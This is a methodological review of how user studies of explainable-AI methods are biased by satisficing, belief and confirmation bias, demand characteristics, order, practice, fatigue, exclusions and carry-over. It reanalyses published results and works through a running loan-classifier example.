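In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) gave 119 machine-learning practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. One group worked in an ordinary coding notebook. The other four groups had interpretability tools, which display explanations of a model, two with static charts and two with interactive dashboards.

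| Group | Minutes | Accuracy | Effort (1–7) | Hints used (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook only | 19.7 | 59.2% | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Charts from a simple model | 3.9 | 44.2% | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 | 42.4% | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Microsoft dashboard | 3.3 | 40.9% | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Google dashboard | 4.6 | 41.7% | 4.7 | 3.5 |

The groups with tools took about a quarter as long or less and scored around 17 percentage points lower, but were more confident. Across the whole study, people who gave more accurate answers tended to be less confident in them (a correlation of −0.25).

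Kaur and colleagues explain this through satisficing, which means settling for an option that seems good enough instead of looking for the best one. Each question had one wrong option that looked right on the charts and another that fitted common assumptions about income, and the researchers argue that the tools led people to choose plausible answers like these. The figures support this only weakly. Two of the five options counted as correct, so guessing would score 40%, and the groups with tools scored between 41% and 44%. Three of the five options were plausible, and those groups chose them 60% of the time, which is also what guessing would produce. The results are stronger evidence that these groups learned little than that the charts led them to particular mistakes.

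The notebook group could also produce explanations, but its members had to find or write some of the code themselves, with links and hints to help. The experiment therefore compares explanations people receive with explanations they have to work for, and that work may have taught them about the model. Effort alone doesn't explain the result, because people with dashboards reported at least as much effort and used as many hints. They complained that the dashboards were burdensome, so much of their effort may have gone into using the interface. Everyone received the same $25 for finishing, so people had no financial reason to keep checking an answer that already looked reasonable.

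### Explanations that match expectations

Belief bias can make a participant answer from her own knowledge, and her beliefs also affect how good an explanation looks to her. Herman argued that an explanation can score well in human evaluation because it resembles the user's faulty idea of the model. Researchers then copy the methods that score well, which carries the bias into later methods.

Herman suggested writing the user's influence into the mathematics so that researchers could control it. Let $f$ be the model's output for an input, $u$ the output the user expects and $g$ the output the explanation implies. A descriptive explanation would make $(f-g)^2$ as small as possible. Herman's extra term is $C(u-g)^2$, where $C$ runs from 0 to 1 and stands for how strongly the user trusts her own judgment over the explanation. The sum of the two terms is smallest at

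$$g = \frac{f + Cu}{1 + C}$$

Suppose the loan model gives an applicant an 80% risk of default, the user expects 20%, and $C$ is 0.5. The best compromise is an explanation that implies a risk of 60%. The user would find this more reasonable than the true figure, but it would be 20 percentage points too low.

Herman's paper contains no experiment, but participants' comments in two other studies fit its argument. Six of Chromik and colleagues' participants thought aloud while exploring the loan model, and some of them called the model illogical when a feature did not have the steady effect they had assumed. In Kaur and colleagues' study, practitioners with static charts wrote that the output matched common sense, and this seems to have discouraged them from looking further.

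### Convincing explanations of wrong outputs

An explanation that only persuades should be about as convincing when the model is wrong as when it is right. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this for image classifiers in 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each. It covered Grad-CAM and BagNet, which produce heatmaps, and ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which match parts of the image to patches from training images. In one task, participants saw an image with an explanation of the model's prediction and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the names of the predicted classes to limit belief bias.

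| Method and images | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM, general images | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, general images | 66.0% | 64.4% |

On average, participants accepted 60% of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, because people who start from a prediction tend to see the explanation as support for it. But the researchers did not include a group without explanations, because an unnamed prediction alone would give participants nothing to judge. Some people may say yes to most things, so without that group the 60% does not measure how much the explanations persuaded anyone. The gap between the two columns is more useful, because a habit of saying yes raises both. It ranges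 from under 2 points for BagNet on general images to almost 20 for ProtoPNet.

In a second task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes at once and had to pick the correct one, so they could not simply accept every explanation. Participants using Grad-CAM had accepted wrong bird predictions most often in the first task, but they did best in this one, choosing correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right, compared with 25% for guessing. When the model was wrong, they chose correctly 26.4% of the time. They could use the heatmaps to identify the class the model predicted, but not to notice that the prediction was wrong.

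*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) included a group that saw no explanations. The participants were high-school graduates who judged answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, most of which they could not solve themselves. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, had written the answers. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people. Besides the group without explanations, one group saw R1's reasoning trace, which is the text it generates before its answer, and one saw a summary of the trace. Another saw a different model's argument for the answer, and the last saw that model's arguments for and against it.

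The researchers defined false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, this is $w/(r+w)$, where $r$ is the share of right answers that people accepted and $w$ is the share of wrong answers they accepted.

| Condition | Right answers accepted ($r$) | Wrong answers accepted ($w$) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
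| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative, and that they increase false trust. But by their own measure, false trust was highest with no explanation. The trace made people accept more right answers without changing how often they accepted wrong ones, which is an improvement. The one-sided argument fits the conclusion better because it increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But the increase for wrong answers was under 4 points, and with about 100 wrong answers per condition, the standard error of such a difference is around 7. False trust was lowest when people saw arguments for both sides, but the study is too small to establish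 that this works better than a trace.

Participants said the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer for 83% of the one-sided arguments, compared with 56.5% of the traces. But a different model wrote the arguments after R1 had answered, so they were not a record of how R1 reached its answer. Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they called the trace helpful and 35.6% when they called it unhelpful, yet their judgments were right less often when they called it helpful (55.8% compared with 66.7%).

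### Demand characteristics and hidden authorship

Demand characteristics are cues from which participants can guess what the researcher hopes to find. If the loan study introduces method B as "our new highlighting", a participant may rate it higher out of politeness. Chromik and colleagues told participants they were evaluating a novel feature and asked for feedback on whether it helped them learn about the model. This may have raised the early ratings. Asking the same question after every test may also have suggested that the researchers expected the answer to change.

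Researchers can remove some of these cues by hiding who or what produced each item. In *Context-aware Code Summary Generation*, Su, Bansal and colleagues (2024) asked 60 programmers to compare short descriptions of computer code without telling them which came from the researchers' own system. They also randomised the order within each pair. In one experiment, programmers preferred descriptions from the researchers' small language model about 215 times and descriptions by human experts about 185 times. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and their average ratings were identical. Su and colleagues did not run a version with the sources named, so their study cannot show how much hiding them mattered.

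Other work suggests that authorship labels can considerably affect how people rate an explanation, even when its text is empty. Shymanski and colleagues describe an experiment by Liu in which placebo explanations increased trust when participants thought they came from a person, but not when they thought they came from a machine.

In the loan study, neutral labels would be "Version A" and "Version B", with researchers varying which method gets which letter. A moderator who talks to participants should not know the assignment either. It also helps to present the explanations in the same format, as Dinu and colleagues did with their bar charts, because participants may be able to tell from a polished display which method the researchers care about. This is harder when the explanations differ in form, as a long reasoning trace and a two-line summary do. Participants who receive no explanation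 will know it, which is another reason to include a placebo group.

The wording of the questions can also bias ratings. All nine statements in Shymanski and colleagues' survey were favourable, for example "I enjoyed the AI agent." People who tend to agree with statements would have raised the ratings in every group, which makes a high average hard to interpret. Using a binary forced choice or mixing favourable and unfavourable statements avoids this problem.

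### When satisfaction is the right measure

Satisfaction ratings are still partial evidence of whether people will use an explanation. A loan officer who finds an explanation confusing or irritating may stop reading it, and then it cannot help, however faithful it is.

Kim and colleagues measured this preference by asking how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before participants chose it over one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2% for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, 8.2% for medium-risk uses and 10.9% for high-risk ones such as autonomous driving. People evidently value explanations enough to give up some accuracy for them, at least in a hypothetical choice. This would be useful to a developer deciding whether to include explanations in a product, and a prediction test would not measure it.

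Ratings can also identify problems that a performance score leaves unexplained. Kaur and colleagues found nearly the same accuracy for charts and dashboards, but the practitioners found the dashboards much harder to use, so a designer would need to fix different things in each. Shymanski and colleagues also cite evidence that ratings from experts in the task are more informative, whereas most studies of explanations use crowd workers.

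People given explanations may be willing to use a model they should reject. Kaur and colleagues planted errors in their data, including a false age of 38 for a tenth of the high earners, then asked the practitioners how suitable the data and model were for real applications, such as a bank's loan decisions. Practitioners with interpretability tools gave more favourable answers than the notebook group, and across the study, higher ratings were associated with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.28).

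The timing of a rating also affects what it means. Kim and colleagues' participants rated their understanding at 3.8 on average after the task and 3.5 after seeing their scores, a smaller fall than among Chromik and colleagues' crowd workers. A rating given before participants see their scores measures first impressions, which matter for whether people try a tool. A later rating is probably a better guide to whether they will keep using it, because by then they will have seen some of their mistakes.

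## Order, practice and fatigue within a session

A participant's answers also depend on how far into the session she gives them. Suppose the loan participant works through forty applications with a single explanation method. She forms an impression of the classifier from the first few, gets quicker and perhaps more accurate over the next dozen or so, and may be skimming by the last ten. These changes can happen with only one method, so they affect between-participant studies as well as within-participant ones.

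### First impressions

Participants can anchor on the first few outputs they see (a primacy effect). If the classifier makes obvious mistakes on three of the first five applications, the participant may distrust it for the rest of the session, even if it makes few mistakes after that.

Nourani, Roy and colleagues tested this in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (2022), which extends a 2021 paper. They used a tool that searched cooking videos for an action, an object and a place. They analysed data from 110 students, who used the tool to check whether kitchen staff followed rules such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards." Four rules involved things the model detected well, such as carrots, and four involved things it often got wrong, such as pineapples. About half of the students saw the model's strengths first, and the others saw its weaknesses first.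 About half of each group also saw explanations, which showed the video segments behind each answer, the activities the model detected in them and its confidence in each detection.

Students who saw the model's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules, by roughly half a standard deviation. But they underestimated how well the model detected the things it was good at, by a similar margin, and were less confident in those estimates. Explanations did not significantly change either effect. Students also predicted whether the model would match particular video frames to a query. They got 60% right with or without explanations, not much better than guessing, but those with explanations were more confident in their predictions.

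Nourani and colleagues conclude that students who saw the strengths first relied on the tool too much. Another possible explanation is that these students met the difficult rules last, when they may have been tired or in a hurry. The analysis combined mistakes from all the rules, so it cannot separate the two explanations. The underestimates are better evidence of anchoring, because students who began with the weaknesses had seen the strengths most recently and still rated them lower.

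Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, controlled the order of errors more tightly. They drew boxes around faces by hand and told crowd workers that a face detector had produced them. Each of the 153 participants saw three rounds of 30 images, with errors in 18 of the 90. Accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, fell from 90% to 70%, or stayed at 80%. The order of errors had no significant effect on trust. However, participants who had to correct the boxes trusted the detector less, and thought it less accurate, than those who only marked each output as right or wrong.

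In a follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) found that participants' impressions of a system can drift even when the system does not change. In their image experiment, participants in every condition thought the detector was becoming less accurate, although its accuracy was constant. In two experiments on classifying text by topic, participants in every condition thought the system was improving when it was not. This drift is a period effect whose direction depends on the task. If everyone in the loan study rated method A halfway through and method B at the end, the drift would look like a difference between the methods.

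### A larger study with small order effects

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two larger experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box as the explanation, which supposedly showed the region that had led a classifier to detect a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it to where they thought the face was.

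In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 images, and the model was right on 60% overall in every condition. Depending on the condition, its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second, stayed at 60%, or fell from 80% to 40%. The table shows how accurately people placed the box, how they rated the model's accuracy and trustworthiness from 1 to 7, and how much of a wrong box their final box still covered.

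| Model accuracy | Participants' accuracy | Rating of model | Overlap with wrong box, easy images | Overlap with wrong box, difficult images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.76 | 3.06 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Constant | 0.75 | 3.11 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Falling | 0.76 | 3.13 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

The last column shows the only result that Pesenti and colleagues clearly interpret as an order effect. People who met most of the errors early followed wrong boxes a little less on difficult images. Their ratings of the model showed no such difference, so a study using only a questionnaire would have missed the effect.

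In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions of 40 images. In the first session, the model was right on 40%, 60% or 80% of the images, depending on the condition. In the second, it was right on 60% for everyone, and all participants saw the same images in the same order. During the first session, people followed the accurate model much more than the inaccurate one (an overlap of 0.70 compared with 0.42). In the second, overlap was almost identical across the three groups, at 0.61 to 0.63, and their ratings did not differ significantly either.

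The first experiment showed everyone in a condition the images in the same random order. If that order happened to be confusing, it would have affected the whole group, and adding participants would not have averaged out the effect.

### Why the results differ

Chance could explain part of the disagreement. Nourani and colleagues had about 55 students in each order group and found an effect of half a standard deviation, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Pesenti and colleagues had about 120 people in each condition and found a difference in ratings of 0.07 standard deviations between the rising and falling conditions, with an interval from about −0.2 to 0.3. That interval excludes an effect on ratings as large as Nourani and colleagues' estimate, but both results are compatible with a small effect.

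The tasks also differed in how much evidence participants could miss. Pesenti and colleagues' participants had to look at every image and could usually see whether the box was on the face, so even those with a bad first impression saw the later evidence. In the cooking task, students chose which videos to open. Someone who trusted the tool might accept its list of matching videos and never find one it had missed, so a favourable first impression could go uncorrected. This would also explain why Pesenti and colleagues found an order effect only on difficult images, where people could not easily check the box.

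The cooking model's errors also followed a pattern. Students could learn that it was good with carrots and bad with pineapples, and first impressions could distort what they learned. The misplaced boxes had no pattern that participants needed to learn. Finally, Pesenti and colleagues told participants between sessions that the model had been updated, which may have led them to judge it afresh. Most explanation studies use the same model throughout and don't announce an update.

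A loan study in which participants can ignore the highlighting is closer to the cooking task. If everyone has to predict an output from the same highlighted application, the study is closer to the face task, and order effects should be smaller. Order had no significant effect on accuracy in Nourani and colleagues' own prediction test, which fits this expectation, but scores were so close to guessing that an effect would have been hard to detect.

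### Practice and fatigue can cancel

Practice and fatigue both change performance over a session, usually in opposite directions. Suppose the loan participant predicts outputs in four blocks of 10 and gets 6, 7, 7 and 6 correct. She scores 13 out of 20 in each half of the session, so comparing the halves shows no period effect, even though she improved and then got worse. Researchers can avoid this mistake by plotting accuracy against question position.

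People get faster both when they become skilled and when they stop trying, so response times are of limited help in telling practice from fatigue. *Analysis of Human Perception in Distinguishing Real and AI-Generated Faces* (2024) found that all 20 participants responded faster in the second half, and attributed this to fatigue. *How Participants Respond to Computer Delays* (2024) also found that people got faster, but attributed this to practice, because participants could finish in under half an hour and earlier work had found that people slow down in longer experiments.

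Accuracy can help decide between these explanations. If people get faster without making more mistakes, practice is the more likely cause. In the study of faces, 13 of the 20 participants were more accurate in the second half, which the researchers attributed to familiarity with the task. But chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The researchers also told participants their scores at the halfway point, which may have changed how they approached the second half.

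### Evidence from labelling work

Most of the evidence on practice and fatigue comes from studies of people labelling data rather than using explanations. Both tasks involve many short, repetitive judgments for little pay. But labellers do not have to form a mental model of a classifier, so they may have less to learn and may tire at a different rate.

In *Social Turing Tests*, Wang, Mohanlal and colleagues (2012) asked people to decide whether social-media profiles were real or fake. Everyone got faster as they went on. Computer scientists recruited as experts stayed equally accurate, even over 50 or 100 profiles, while crowd workers tended to become less accurate over about ten profiles. Each participant saw the profiles in a random order, so harder profiles at the end cannot explain the decline.

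Wang and colleagues call this decline survey fatigue, but ten profiles at around 20 seconds each take less than four minutes. It seems more likely that the crowd workers, who earned about a cent per profile, were putting in less effort. The researchers plot the decline but do not test it statistically. They dismiss a rise in Chinese workers' accuracy around the tenth profile as an anomaly, but without a test it is hard to know how much of the preceding fall was also noise.

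Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, found almost no decline in accuracy over much longer periods. They analysed millions of image descriptions, questions and checks that crowd workers produced over several months. Among workers who completed at least 100 batches of one kind of task, accuracy went from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions, 88.4% to 87.5% for questions with answers, and 88.1% to 89.0% for checks. Workers became about 25% faster at checking, from 4.5 seconds per item to under 3.4. Their descriptions and questions became slightly more repetitive, and about 7% of those writing descriptions resorted to sentences that would fit almost any image.

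These results come from people who chose to continue. Of the 2,674 workers who wrote descriptions, only 657 reached 100 batches. Tired workers could take a break or find other work, and those whose accuracy was falling may have left before they lowered the average. In a separate experiment, Hata and colleagues showed some workers their accuracy score and required 96% for acceptance. Of the 267 who completed at least one batch under those conditions, 200 stopped after their score fell below the threshold. Participants in an explanation study usually lose their payment if they stop halfway, so tired participants remain in the data.

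In a small recent study, agreement between labellers fell sharply. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

where $P$ is the share of pairs of labels that match and $k$ is the number of possible labels, here five. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, which means that matching pairs fell from about 94% to 68%. Uninterrupted runs of the same label also became longer, from an average of about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, most consistently for two of the students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on autopilot.

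The longer runs are weaker evidence of lost attention than they appear. If the tweets came in random order with the dataset's overall mix of labels, even a careful labeller would produce runs averaging about 1.6. A later batch with more tweets of one kind would raise that average even if attention stayed the same. The work was also spread over more than two months, so it provides little evidence about what happens within an hour. Labelling speed did not predict agreement, but agreement was higher when the students labelled a tweet at nearly the same time. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute of each other and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that university deadlines spread the work out. Tiredness within a session may have contributed, but the study cannot separate it from changes in how each student applied the labels over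 several weeks.

### Direct measurements in explanation studies

Few studies of explanations report how performance changed during the session. Shymanski and colleagues compared people's errors about pension ages in the practice section with their errors in the test.

| Group | Error in practice (years) | Error in test (years) | Improvement (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 | 0.36 |
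| Placebo explanation | 3.36 | 3.05 | 0.31 |
| Actionable explanation | 2.95 | 2.52 | 0.43 |

The third group improved by 0.43 years, but people without explanations improved by 0.36 years, so most of the gain probably came from practice or easier test cases. A researcher who tested only the third group might have credited the explanations with the whole improvement. Comparing the two gains may understate what the explanations taught, because people who read actionable ones were already more accurate during practice.

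In Baer and colleagues' 20 training trials, practice helped people only when the explanations gave them enough to learn from. With fully correct heatmaps, average accuracy was reliably above chance by the seventh trial and stayed there. With 85% correct heatmaps, it rose slightly towards the end but was still not significantly different from chance. With heatmaps that were only 70% or 55% correct, it stayed near chance throughout.

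People may learn some explanation methods faster than others, whereas the sum used earlier for a participant's score assumes that practice adds the same amount under every method. If people learn one method in five trials and another in fifteen, a short session will favour the first even if the second is better in the long run. González and colleagues found that participants took longer to learn from integrated gradients than from plain gradients. Balancing the order of the methods in a crossover does not remove this problem, because the size of the practice effect depends on the method.

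The evidence for fatigue is more anecdotal. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) asked people to mark arousals (brief disturbances of sleep) with help from an AI. The study took about 5.5 hours per participant, and marking took notably longer when the AI support included explanations. In the final phase, which had no explanations, one participant finished in five minutes by checking only the events that the AI had flagged. The researchers attribute this to trust in the AI, but tiredness after several hours of similar work is an equally plausible reason.

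### How a longer explanation can lose through fatigue

Explanations that take longer to read lengthen the session unless researchers ask fewer questions. Narayanan and colleagues measured three to four extra seconds for each additional line, so ten more lines per explanation would add at least twenty minutes to a session of forty questions. Format also affects timing. In *Less or More* (2025), a study of AI recommendations on very small devices, always-visible explanations in unstructured text slowed people's choices more than twice as much as structured ones.

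Suppose a short and a long explanation of a loan classifier are equally informative, and a fresh participant predicts 80% of the classifier's outputs correctly with either. After 12 minutes of work, her accuracy falls by one percentage point per minute. Two groups each judge 36 applications.

| | Short explanation | Long explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 60 seconds |
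| Total time | 12 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Accuracy at the start | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy at the end | 80% | 56% |
| Average accuracy | 80% | 72% |

The group given the long explanation scores 8 points lower because of fatigue alone. If each group judged 12 applications instead, both would average 80%. In a within-participant study, the long explanation would also lower scores with the short one, because people who started with the long one would already be tired.

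Giving both groups the same amount of time creates the opposite problem. In 12 minutes, the group with the long explanation would see only a third as many applications and so get less practice. It is safer to keep the session short enough that neither group tires, and to report accuracy by position in the session as well as on average.

Fatigue is sometimes part of what a study should measure. If loan officers will read these explanations all day, an explanation that tires them is worse in practice, and a long session is the right test. But researchers should then conclude that the long explanation is more tiring, not that it is less informative.

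### Shorter sessions, breaks and practice

The most obvious remedy is to ask each person fewer questions. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) gave each participant 25 questions from a pool of 100, which covered a wide range of material without overloading anyone. Each person then provides less data, however, so researchers need more people. A very short session may also end before participants have learned to use the explanation.

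Sessions are harder to shorten when the material is complex. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked participants to compare pairs of AI-written fixes for security flaws. They limited the study to four rounds and 75 minutes, but each round still involved reading source code, giving twelve ratings, making two choices and writing two justifications. Participants who passed the attention checks took 68 minutes on average, so many were probably working close to the limit.

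Breaks may help, but Hata and colleagues cite evidence that people misjudge how much rest they need and perform worse when they return too early. Researchers should set the length of a break instead of only offering one. They should also put breaks at the same points for everyone, since a break that always falls between method A and method B would mean that participants are rested when they start B.

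Practice trials let people learn the interface before the measured trials begin. Pesenti and colleagues used six, and Iannone and colleagues showed a five-minute video with a worked example that they did not reuse. Six trials may be enough for learning to move a box, but Baer and colleagues' results suggest that learning how an explanation relates to a model takes longer. A small pilot study can show how many trials people need before their accuracy levels off. Practice items also shape first impressions of the model, so it should make mistakes in them about as often as it usually does. Some researchers alternate training and test questions throughout the session instead of finishing all the practice first.

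Researchers can also randomise the order of questions separately for each participant, as Schuff and colleagues and Wang and colleagues did. An unlucky set of first questions then affects only one person and adds noise to the results. Iannone and colleagues showed everyone the four security flaws in the same order. They balanced the conditions across the rounds, so the order should not bias their main comparisons, but they could not tell whether answers changed because people had learned something or because the next flaw was different. Randomising the order solves that problem but does not reduce fatigue, so if one method takes longer, people using it will still be more tired at the end.

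### Attention checks and exclusions

An attention check is a question that anyone who has read the material should be able to answer. Iannone and colleagues put two in each round, asking for plain facts such as the name of a newly added piece of code. They excluded people who failed at least five of the eight, which removed 26 of 119 responses. For their check, Nourani and colleagues added a kitchen rule that sounded sensible but contradicted the videos, and excluded the six students out of 116 who got it wrong.

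An attention check may not show whether participants are attending to the parts of a study that matter. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) hid a test inside an AI's explanation, and participants did not notice it. The researchers concluded that they had hidden it too well. It was in the easiest question, where everyone had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed, so participants had little reason to read further. Excluding them would have removed people for a sensible decision. Response time was no better a guide to quality. Before seeing the AI's suggestion, people who answered in under two seconds were right 65.4% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who took more than twenty.

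Exclusions can also introduce bias when they depend on the condition. If a long explanation makes more people fail the checks, removing them leaves an unusually patient group that can't be fairly compared with everyone who saw the short explanation. Pesenti and colleagues reported similar exclusion rates in every condition, between 6% and 8% of answers in both experiments, and got the same results in the first experiment when they kept answers given just before the time limit.

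Researchers can avoid the problem by screening people before assigning them to a condition. Hata and colleagues found that a worker's average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy at the end of their work to within 3.4 percentage points on average, so a short screening task could be informative. The remaining participants would be more careful than typical users, which limits how far the results apply.

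Researchers should choose the exclusion rule before they see the results. Otherwise, they could compare cut-offs of four, five and six failed checks and keep the one that favours their method, perhaps without realising it. What the rule measures also matters. Honeycutt and colleagues excluded people who misjudged more than a quarter of either the correct or the incorrect outputs, which was reasonable because they were studying trust. In a forward-simulation study, excluding people with low accuracy would remove the people the explanation had failed to help.

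### Participants who use language models

Attention checks no longer reliably show that a person did the work. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated that around 30% of crowd workers used a language model to summarise a text when given no instructions about using one. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completed surveys and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, as reported in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*.

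Neither study involved explanations, and people have more reason to hand over a writing task than a series of quick clicks. Written justifications are therefore the part of an explanation study that participants are most likely to give to a chatbot. But a participant could also paste a loan application and its highlighting into a chatbot and ask what the classifier would do. The score would then measure how well the chatbot used the highlighting. If people do this more often when an explanation is long or confusing, the worse explanation could even appear better.

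Pesenti and colleagues' limit of six seconds per image left almost no time to consult a chatbot, but a limit that short would not work for explanations that people need to read. Supervised sessions suit longer tasks better, although they cost more and usually involve fewer people. Before recruiting, researchers can also give the questions and attention checks to a language model. If it passes the checks and scores well, they will need other evidence that the answers came from people, such as a record of typing or a supervised group for comparison.

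## Why participants cannot set aside a model they have learned

Suppose the loan participant has worked through twenty applications with highlighting method A and learned from the highlighting that the classifier rejects people with high debt. She still knows this when she moves on to method B. The more she learned from method A, the more she differs from a participant who starts with method B.

Drug trials in which patients switch treatments have a similar problem, but doctors can often solve it by waiting. If a drug loses half its concentration every six hours, only about 3% is left after 30 hours, and the patient can start the next treatment almost unaffected by the first. Nobody knows a comparable waiting time for a mental model. Waiting for participants to forget would also defeat the purpose, because researchers want explanations to leave a lasting understanding. This kind of trial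 also does not suit treatments that cure people, since a cured patient cannot test a second treatment, and a participant who has understood the classifier is in much the same position.

### What carries over

The sum used earlier for a participant's score had a single term for carry-over, which combines at least four things that need different remedies.

One reason is that participants remember particular items. If the same applicant appears in both halves of the study, the participant may remember that the classifier refused the application. Using new applications in the second half removes this problem, provided they are not near copies of the old ones.

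New applications do not remove a participant's beliefs about the model, such as that debt matters and postcode does not. She can apply them to people she has never seen. If method B explains the same classifier, these beliefs will raise her score whether or not method B's explanations are good. If it explains a different classifier, they may help or mislead her.

She has also become better at the task. She knows where to look on the screen, what the yellow marking means and how long to spend on each application. Most of this is the practice effect discussed earlier, which helps with any model. But some of what she has learned applies to only one explanation method. Someone used to a display in which yellow means "important" will misread one in which yellow means "raises the risk".

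A participant's standard for ratings may have changed too. If she has just spent twenty minutes with a confusing method A, her three out of five for method B doesn't mean the same as a three from someone who has seen only B. The change can shift the ratings even if she learned nothing from either method.

Researchers who run a within-participant study must therefore use either the same classifier for both explanation methods or a different one for each. If they use the same classifier, participants' beliefs about it can carry over in full. Using a second classifier helps only if participants notice that the rule they learned for the first one no longer applies, and their scores may not show whether they noticed.

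### Two loan models that mostly agree

Suppose researchers train two classifiers. The debt model rejects applicants who owe more than half a year's income, and the tenure model rejects applicants who have been in their job for less than two years. People in new jobs often have debts, so the models give the same output on 14 of the 20 test applications.

The participant learns the debt model with method A. When she moves on to the tenure model with method B, she ignores the new highlighting and keeps applying the debt rule. She gets 14 of 20 applications right, or 70%, while guessing would give 50%. The researchers attribute the 20 points above chance to understanding gained from method B, although she has learned nothing about the tenure model. Separately scoring the six applications on which the two models give different answers would reveal the mistake, because she gets all six wrong.

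A more realistic participant learns something from method B and falls back on the debt rule for the rest. If she works out the tenure model's output on a share $s$ of applications, and the models agree on a share $a$ of the others, she scores

$$s + (1-s)\,a$$

A newcomer who learns just as much from method B but guesses the rest scores $s + (1-s)/2$. Carry-over therefore adds $(1-s)(a - 1/2)$ to the score. The table shows what happens when $s$ is 40%.

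| Test cases on which the models agree | Debt rule only | Debt rule plus what method B taught | Newcomer with method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 94% | 70% |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 82% | 70% |
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 6 of 20 | 30% | 58% | 70% |

Method B looks 12 points better than it would with newcomers when the models agree on 14 cases, and 12 points worse when they agree on only six, so that the low score is wrongly attributed to a good explanation. When they agree on ten cases, the scores match, but only because the debt rule is then no more accurate than guessing. The top row also covers a study that explains the same classifier twice. A participant who fully learned the classifier from method A gets every case right, whatever method B shows her.

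Like the prior beliefs discussed earlier, the debt rule hides differences between explanation methods. With agreement on 14 cases, a 10-point lead among newcomers would shrink to 6 points.

Real loan models can disagree a good deal even when they are built for the same purpose. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, trained one credit-risk classifier on 200 examples and another on 5,000. They measured compatibility, the share of cases the older model got right that the newer one also got right:

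$$C = \frac{\text{cases both models got right}}{\text{cases the older model got right}}$$

The newer models were more accurate overall, but they made mistakes on about a third of the cases their predecessors had handled correctly: 34% for a simple linear classifier and 37% for a small neural network. If the older linear model was right 70% of the time, it and the newer version would disagree on at least 24% of applications.

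### Updates that break a learned rule

Bansal and colleagues also tested how such changes affect people. Crowd workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not. Workers could accept a label, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 if it was wrong, or have the object checked perfectly, which earned them nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its mistakes followed a pattern, such as mislabelling every blue square. The true labels were random, so workers could not get better at spotting defects and could only learn when to trust Marvin.

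Halfway through the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some workers, Marvin now made only some of its old mistakes, for example only those on small blue squares, and their performance improved. For others, Marvin began to make mistakes on objects it used to get right, and these workers did worse than people whose Marvin stayed at 80%.

Under these payments, a worker can earn less with an outdated rule than with no rule. A worker who knows the original pattern accepts the 80 correct labels in every 100 and earns $3.20. If the update moves all the mistakes to other objects and she keeps following the old pattern, she still accepts 80 labels, but 15 are now wrong and she earns $0.20. Someone who knew nothing about the pattern and accepted every label would earn $1.00.

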